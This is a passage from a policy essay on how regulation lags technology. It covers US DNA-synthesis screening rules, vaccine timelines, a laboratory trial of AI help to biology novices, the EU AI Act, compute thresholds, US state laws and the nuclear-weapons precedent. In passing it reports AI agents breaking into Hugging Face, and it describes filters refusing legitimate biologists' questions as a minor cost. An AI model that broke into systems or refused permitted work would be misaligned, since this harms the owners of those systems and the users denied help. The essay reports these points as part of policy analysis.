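The repair doesn't affect companies that don't screen. In the United States, the problem has been known since 2002, when scientists built poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, and how the government and industry then added to it in a series of reactive steps. Gammack, who heads a company that makes DNA, points out in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a provider that skips it may win the customer.

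President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led the White House science office to issue its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Under the framework, researchers with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers' duties began on 26 April 2025 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*). Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in his order, and takes full effect in October 2027 (Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

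The new policy is stricter. Suppliers must run orders through screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy is enforced through federal funding, so it covers only part of the market.

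| Compulsory by October 2027 | Still voluntary |
|---|---|
| Purchases with federal life-science funding | Purchases by privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals |
| Screening of orders of 50 nucleotides (DNA or RNA letters) or more | Screening of shorter orders |
| Controls on new benchtop machines that print DNA | Replacing machines that laboratories already own |
| Screening by suppliers to federally funded researchers | Screening by suppliers that serve only other customers |

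*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes three American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticised the exemption for short orders and hoped that companies would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the rules apply only in the United States and that pathogens can be altered without ordering DNA.

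China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so a customer refused in America could try elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules. That would still miss suppliers that sell only at home.

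Two bills in Congress would extend screening to every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leading DNA makers, supported compulsory screening in a June 2026 open letter, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NTI wants Congress to pass a combined bill early in 2027 and the Commerce Department to issue rules within a year, so binding rules would arrive in about 2028 if nothing goes wrong. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers by 2030. Because up to a fifth might still not do both, they also want to keep attackers from learning which companies those are.

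Slower AI progress might not have made much difference to this delay. For 21 years after the poliovirus experiment, AI played little part in the danger and the government imposed no general duty to screen. The AI order of 2023 started the current round of rule-making, which a change of administration then interrupted. Alarm about AI seems to have done more to speed up the response than the two decades before it. But design tools could change a great deal in the four years from that order to October 2027, and the new rules will have to work for whatever tools exist then.

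### Vaccines: 326 days and the goal of 100

If screening fails, a population needs vaccines or drugs. For Covid-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a vaccine that had been through a large trial, according to CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development. Britain gave that authorisation, to the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

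| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence published to start of large trial | 11 January to 27 July | 198 |
| Start of large trial to first result | 27 July to 9 November | 105 |
| First result to authorisation | 9 November to 2 December | 23 |

Design took up very little of the 326 days. Moderna, which made a rival vaccine, had finalised its sequence by 13 January, so a perfect AI designer would have saved it about two days. The large trial took 105 days because volunteers needed two doses three weeks apart and the companies then had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease, which faster computers would not have sped up. If AI had halved the time for everything else, the total would have fallen to about 216 days. If it had eliminated everything else, the trial would still have taken 105 days.

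CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days, a goal the G7 governments endorsed in 2021. A trial like the one in 2020 wouldn't fit in that time, so CEPI wants to do most of the work before an outbreak. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for families of dangerous viruses, factories and trial sites would stand ready, and regulators would agree in advance what evidence from related vaccines and volunteers' immune responses is enough for emergency use. The goal is therefore much more realistic for a virus that resembles one already studied than for an unfamiliar one.

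Parts of the plan have worked. In Rwanda in 2024, health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine against Marburg virus nine days after the government declared an outbreak. In Uganda in early 2025, a trial of a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, began four days after the declaration. Researchers already had candidate vaccines and some doses for both outbreaks, so neither case shows how fast they could develop a vaccine from scratch. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been quickest to develop in 2020.

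Most people are also protected only long after a vaccine is authorised. A year after Britain's decision, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. AI may speed up the choice of prototypes and the analysis of immune responses, but making and delivering billions of doses is physical work. Vaccines are therefore close to the case in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models where only the dangerous technology speeds up. Slower progress would help here, provided governments paid for the preparations. Gronvall, quoted by 王, wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness because they also work against natural pandemics.

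### The trial of novices in a laboratory

How urgent this is depends on how much AI helps an attacker. The best public evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. For eight weeks the volunteers worked without guidance in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

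Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But people with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, including growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

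The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, it would have needed about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't rule out an important one.

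The study was also out of date by the time it was published. The volunteers with AI got access to GPT-5 only on the 28th of the 39 laboratory days, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the first session. If AI's time horizon on software tasks doubles every four months, it grows almost fourfold in that time. Skill at biology may not grow at the same rate, but regulators who read the results in February were reading about models that developers had already replaced.

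The trial itself therefore delays the response. Governments and companies need to know how much a model helps before they can choose sensible restrictions, and cells take as long to grow as they did before AI. A larger trial would give a firmer answer, but the models it tested would be even older by the time it finished. Researchers could run the same trial continuously instead of starting a new one each time, and counting intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, gives more information from fewer people. Slower AI progress would also help, even if the trials stayed the same. If capability doubled every eight months, the same results would have arrived about one doubling late instead of two.

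### Developers decide before the evidence arrives

AI companies have dealt with this lag by setting thresholds in advance and acting when they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed one. In 2025 Anthropic's threshold was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI's High level in biology was similar and covered models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Its Critical level covered models that could help experts develop new threats, or that could carry out the whole process using laboratory equipment without human intervention.

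Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards on 22 May 2025, five weeks before the volunteers began work. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in July, during the trial. Both companies described the decision as a precaution and did not claim to have shown that their models had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic had some evidence from a test in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 suggests that written tests overstate how much AI helps, although its interval just reaches 2.5.

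Acting before the evidence is in makes sense here because an unnecessary precaution does little harm, mainly to biologists whose legitimate questions a filter refuses. But the approach leaves outsiders dependent on the developer's judgement. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Anthropic published that report nine months after it first applied the stricter safeguards. METR reviewed another part of the report and found the company's conclusion there inadequately supported, which is a reason to want such reviews before a model's release.

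### Do skill and materials keep this route slow?

Many biologists reply that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Making a pathogen takes steady hands, equipment, the right materials and the experience to notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and a chatbot provides none of these. The trial largely supports them. About 19 out of 20 volunteers failed at the core tasks, even though Hong and colleagues gave them a working laboratory and materials, both of which a real attacker would have to find. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

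But the trial tested novices, who often can't tell when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that trained people can judge a model's suggestions and ask better questions. AI may therefore help a trained biologist who lacks one speciality more than it helps a beginner, but the trial didn't test that. Skill was also less of a barrier to growing cells than specialists expected. They had thought it depended on skills passed on in person, yet more than half of the volunteers without AI managed it. Filters and interfaces will also change, and a model with access to a camera could teach some of what volunteers learned from YouTube.

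DNA is hard to get for a harmful purpose partly because companies check their orders, and for most customers that checking remains voluntary. Each supplier that skips it makes such DNA easier to get, so anyone who relies on this barrier has a reason to want compulsory screening. Matt Field of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in an article summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, found that plenty of hurdles remain, but quoted an expert who expected the risk to be much higher within a year without intervention.

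If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, slowing all AI progress would do little to reduce this risk, and the most useful measures would be those that protect materials and prepare vaccines. If models are making that skill less necessary, the main problem is the years it takes to set up rules and factories, and more time would help a lot. It isn't clear from present evidence which is right. IFP proposes delaying bad actors' access to the most dangerous biological capabilities while speeding up defences. This avoids holding back everything else, but it is difficult to apply to protein design. Anyone who downloaded the open-source tools in 2023 still has them, and researchers use the same tools to look for medicines, which is why Beal told The Tech that his biggest worry was people overreacting and trying to shut everything down.

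## The EU AI Act and American AI laws against the pace of new models

The American rules on DNA screening will have taken four years to reach full effect, and they cover one kind of purchase. Lawmakers have more to settle when they write laws on AI in general. The European Union's AI Act has taken the longest. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on the most capable models in August 2026, 63 months later.

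### Why law tends to come late

Scholars described this problem long before modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge pointed out that people can easily change a young technology but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time they see the harms, the economy depends on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wrote in 2011 about the pacing problem, the widening gap between new technologies and the law. He attributed the gap to statutes that describe technology as it was when legislators wrote them, and to legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to adjust.

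The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned, described an "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Policymakers who act on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capability may catch them unprepared.

The faster AI progresses, the harder it is for legislators to wait for clear evidence of a danger before they start work on a law. Suppose that 24 months pass between the first clear evidence and the point where the technology is too entrenched to change easily. The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, so legislators working at that speed would have to start 15 months before the evidence was clear. If AI progressed twice as fast and the window shrank to 12 months, they would have to start 27 months before the evidence was clear.

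Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers from AI but did not know what form they would take. The company therefore backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and left stricter rules for later. He now thinks stricter rules are due, and worries that governments' first steps are "at least a year out of step" with AI.

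### From proposal to enforcement

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the proposal barely touched GPT-3, the best-known model of the time. EU governments began drafting rules for general-purpose AI late in 2021 and agreed on their version six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, and negotiators settled on a two-level version of the rules in December.

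The table lists the Act's main dates alongside METR's 50% time horizon for the best models. The early figures are METR's first estimates, which it has since revised somewhat. Most of the later dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Date | Step | Months since proposal | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | GPT-3, about 9 seconds |
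| December 2023 | Agreement, now with rules for general-purpose models | 32 | GPT-4, about 5 minutes |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | 39 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 18 minutes |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 | o1, about 40 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines | 51 | GPT-5 (released five days later), about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| August 2026 | Commission can fine providers of these models | 63 | Claude Mythos Preview, beyond the 16 hours METR could measure reliably |
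| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing | 79 | – |
| August 2028 | Duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 87 | – |

Between the proposal and enforcement, the horizon grew at least 6,400-fold, or 12 to 13 doublings. At half that pace it would have grown 80-fold, to about 12 minutes, and the Commission would have started enforcing the rules on models like those of spring 2024. This assumes legislators would have worked just as fast without the alarm ChatGPT caused, which is doubtful.

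The slowness also helped. If the EU had passed the 2021 text within a year or two, the law would have contained almost nothing on the models that now worry people most. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said when enforcement began that "Europe anticipated this development", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. That fairly describes the 2023 agreement, but the 2021 proposal anticipated very little of the development.

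Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit started work three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

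The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mondaq reports that some of the questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The law had required these summaries for a year, so a rule that companies can ignore without a fine may have little effect.

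The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect in August 2026 for most uses and a year later for products. The EU postponed them because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up the authorities to enforce them. The postponement itself seems to have caused some delay. In November the Commission criticised Estonia for having no supervision framework, and the responsible minister, Liisa Pakosta, partly blamed the EU for changing the law in the meantime (ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*).

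Except for some systems for public authorities, high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates fall under the duties only if their makers significantly change the design. A company could sell recruitment software in November 2027 and keep it outside these duties for years. This exemption matters most for gradual disempowerment, because the duties govern how employers, banks and officials hand decisions to AI. It would largely leave the risks from hackers and runaway models unchanged.

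### How a compute threshold ages

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. When negotiators chose that number in 2023, outsiders thought that GPT-4 and very few other models had passed it. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

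Ansari's companion papers on governing computing power disagree with parts of the current approach, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. But whether the threshold should rise depends on what it is meant to catch. Genewein and colleagues estimate that higher spending and cheaper hardware together multiply the computing used in the largest training runs by about 3.75 a year, or about 53 times in three years, so a threshold meant to pick out the frontier should have risen about 50-fold. Over the same three years, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result 27-fold. A model as able as a 10^25 model of late 2023 would therefore need only about 4 × 10^23 by late 2026, and a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of ability should have fallen by the same factor.

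The right choice depends on the danger. If a model can talk a novice through making a pathogen, it remains just as dangerous after better models appear, unless vaccines and screening have improved. In cybersecurity, a model well behind the frontier may do little harm, because defenders have had better tools for months. A single number cannot suit both cases, and a unit of 36 people has a practical reason to favor raising it.

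Computing spent when people use a model weakens the threshold further. A model that writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can match a bigger model that answers straight away. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the trade:

effective training computing = T × m^0.7

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much computing per task performs roughly like one trained with 10^27. The same model would need only about 27 times as much computing per task to match one at the EU's threshold. These figures depend on an uncertain exponent that converts extra computing per task into equivalent training computing. The studies behind it suggest a range of 0.5 to 1, which means the model would need between 10 and 100 times as much computing per task to match the threshold.

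Ord also gives reasons to doubt how far this goes. With many methods, more computing eventually stops helping, and the gains are largest on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where somebody can check the answer. A user who relies on this route has to pay for the extra computing every time, and the need for it also limits how many copies can run at once. That could give people a short time to study very capable systems while they are still too expensive for most purposes. The gap in the threshold therefore first helps well-funded users, such as a hostile government.

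Legislators could count this computing too, but Ord points out that they would then be regulating how people use a model and would lose the simple test of which models are dangerous. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the European, American and British threshold schemes deals with computing at the point of use. He lists twenty ways to govern it, such as monitoring by cloud companies, and judges that commercial technology for fifteen is already in production. None of the twenty is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself.

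### The American path

American legislators mostly adopted the same kind of threshold, at 10^26 operations. That figure first appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing in part that a law aimed at the biggest models could give a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. It took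 effect in January 2026, about two years after SB 1047 was introduced. California adopted rules for frontier models in much less time than the EU by leaving out most of what companies had opposed.

Other states followed. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, which puts more emphasis on audits. A similar bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House told the state's Senate leader that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

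Congress has spent much of its time on AI debating whether states may regulate it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 proposed a three-year ban (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

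Companies have a reasonable case for a single national law. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the same panel that some state rules require websites to check users' ages while others limit the information they may keep for those checks. He said such conflicts are hardest for small firms to manage. But a national law that blocks stricter state laws would override the legislatures that have acted fastest.

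The leading federal bill in December 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July. The first version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These requirements would cover the research METR examined at Anthropic. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, though Democrats will control both chambers from January.

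Until Congress acts, the only national commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It came only eleven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, but no court can enforce it.

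### When governments move fast

Law sometimes keeps pace with AI. In October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Within five months of ChatGPT's release, Britain announced funding for a team to study frontier models, and that team became its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The United States announced its own institute the same week. In April 2026, the British institute was able to test Claude Mythos Preview in the same month Anthropic announced it.

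All of these came from governments using powers and budgets they already had, so no legislature had to pass a new law first. The institutes also had an easier job than a regulator because they study models and advise on them, and neither can stop a release.

The US government imposed its first chip controls quickly but was slow to close the gaps in them. Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the first limits, and the Commerce Department took a year to close that gap. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and Lau and colleagues report that the department did not issue a rule against this until 16 November 2026, more than four years after the first controls. A government can also reverse controls quickly. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and by the following May it had approved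 nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale, although none had shipped.

Legislatures can also be quick when the harm is specific. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after its Grok tool produced sexualised images of real people and possible images of child abuse (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). An EU ban on AI systems that generate such material began to apply about eleven months later, on 2 December. On the same day the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. Legislators could add the ban to a package of amendments already under way, and they didn't need a new test to recognise the harm.

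Loss of control is much harder to legislate for because specialists still disagree about how to measure it. DNA screening falls in between, because the harm is clear but the American rules are still incomplete.

### Laws that can update themselves

Some critics think quick legislation is the greater danger, because an early law can lock in bad rules. Colorado is their best example. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law on AI. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law, which had not yet taken effect, with a lighter one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Because Colorado's early rules were easy to remove, the case is weak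 evidence that bad laws get stuck and better evidence that an early law is vulnerable while its benefits are still hypothetical.

Legislators can also write a law on the assumption that it will go out of date. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when technology makes that necessary, which it can do without a new law. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, including after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. This power deals with much of Ord's objection if somebody notices the model in time.

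The first of these powers had had little effect by the spring of 2026. In February the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. This may be partly because companies need to know which rules will apply to a model before they spend a year building it, and frequent changes to the threshold make that harder.

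SB 53 instead requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework can change with every model, and legislators don't have to predict the technology. The drawback is that the company decides what counts as safe enough. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

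A third approach is for legislators to agree now on a strict duty that takes effect only when a test shows that models have reached some level of ability. This would answer the evidence dilemma fairly well, since nobody would have to comply until the evidence arrived, and no further debate would be needed then. But it depends on a test that stays reliable as models improve. If a legislature had tied such a duty to METR's time horizon in 2025, it would have had no reliable reading for the strongest models between May and November 2026.

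## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1970: a precedent for late governance

AI laws are too recent to show how a late law works out over decades. Nuclear weapons have a much longer history, and writers on AI policy often look to it for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do. Governments responded to different parts of the nuclear danger at very different speeds. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, 25 years after the United States first used the bomb, but the speed of the technology explains only some of the delay.

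### Warnings before the bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later assigned his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, he asked other physicists to stop publishing their results, but a team in Paris published anyway. Hatz reports that Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard found that his attempts at restraint had limited or ambiguous success. In August 1939 he helped draft the letter from Albert Einstein that moved President Roosevelt to start American research on a bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. The German programme did not get far, so his warning probably did more to hasten the weapon than to restrain it.

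The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. He urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and to begin talks on international control before it was finished. Bohr thought he had persuaded Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, he mainly left the impression that he might be a security risk. In September, two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union did so in just under five.

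In June 1945, five weeks before the first test, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long, and that using the bomb without warning would set off an arms race. Most of these predictions proved right, and several reached heads of government, so lack of foresight explains little of the delay in governing nuclear weapons.

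### Control plans and growing stockpiles

Within eight months of Hiroshima, the US government had a detailed plan for international control. A group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, wrote it for a committee under two officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group thought inspection alone would not be enough, so it proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear facility. Any national uranium mine would then be a violation in itself, and inspectors wouldn't have to guess its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries so that nobody gained much if the arrangement collapsed. Part of the plan depended on supplying power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb, which the group wrongly thought was possible.

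On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. President Truman had chosen Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch's speech began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. Under his plan, a survey of Soviet resources would come first, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

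Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. The United States would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would stay. In July the Americans tested two more bombs in the Pacific. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. Negotiations continued until 1949, according to the 2026 essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957.

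| Year | Event | US warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | First test, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal report and Baruch Plan | 9 | 0 |
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 170 | 1 |
| 1952 | First American thermonuclear test | 841 | 50 |
| 1957 | IAEA begins work | 5,543 | 660 |
| 1962 | Cuban Missile Crisis | 25,540 | 3,322 |
| 1963 | Hotline and partial test ban | 28,133 | 4,238 |
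| 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, open for signature since 1968, takes effect | 26,008 | 11,643 |

The American figures are official, and those from 1962 onwards appear in the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures are outside estimates, mostly from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list that an Indian disarmament campaign reposted. By 2013, Russia had still released so little information that Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, had to estimate its stockpile from officials' remarks and American assessments.

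Between the Baruch Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, the American stockpile doubled about every 17 months. The thermonuclear device the United States tested in 1952, which used a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion, was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955.

The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and had fallen by 17% when the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect, so the treaty did not cause that decline. The Soviet stockpile kept growing. The NPT lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament, and its other members agree not to acquire any. Kristensen and Norris estimate that the world's stockpile peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

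### How long each response took

The lags below run from the point when each danger arose, because nobody needed a hotline to a rival that had no bomb.

| Response | Danger arises | Response begins to work | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control in the United States | First test, July 1945 | New commission takes over, January 1947 | 1.5 years |
| Coded locks on weapons abroad | First US weapons in Europe, 1954 | President Kennedy orders locks, June 1962 | About 8 years |
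| Crisis communication | Soviet test, August 1949 | Hotline opens, August 1963 | 14 years |
| Limits on testing | First test, July 1945 | Partial test ban, October 1963 | 18 years |
| Limits on spread | Soviet test, August 1949 | NPT takes effect, March 1970 | 20.5 years |
| Limits on US and Soviet missiles | Soviet test, August 1949 | First arms limitation agreements, October 1972 | 23 years |

Domestic control was quick because one legislature could settle it. Congress considered a military-backed bill in October 1945 and a rival one in December, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. But the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into the fight for civilian control at home than into analysing the plans for international control.

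The technical devices took longer, although no foreign government had to agree to them. Coded locks stop anyone without the code from setting off a weapon. Some commanders disliked them because a lock could fail or delay a weapon's use in wartime. The US Navy kept its submarine missiles without them throughout the Cold War. Protection against accidents came even later. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. A redesigned safety system to address such failures entered service only in the late 1970s.

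The hotline needed little new technology. During the Cuban crisis, the Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. The economist Thomas Schelling and others had already suggested a direct link. After the crisis, the two governments took ten months to build a teleprinter line. In the 14 years before that, the danger had not been vivid enough to make them do it, and their combined stockpile grew about 190-fold.

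### Why international control took so long

If abruptness caused the delay, slower progress might have prevented it. Few members of Congress knew about the bomb before August 1945, and Truman learned the details only after he became president that April. Yet the shock also made people willing to consider ideas they would normally have dismissed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a rare moment when influential Americans seriously considered giving up the US nuclear monopoly. Diplomats had enough time to draft a plan. They had an official one ten months after Hiroshima, and more than three years to discuss it before the first Soviet test.

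Secrecy probably did more damage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. Many officials shared his confidence, so they expected the American monopoly to last and worried too little about an arms race. The Soviet test surprised most American planners. Secrecy misled Stalin much less, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies were passing him information from inside the project. In a 2022 study of the bomb project, which Hatz reviews, Toby Ord draws the lesson that even with wartime security, key ideas in AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind, so a developer cannot count on a long lead for safety work.

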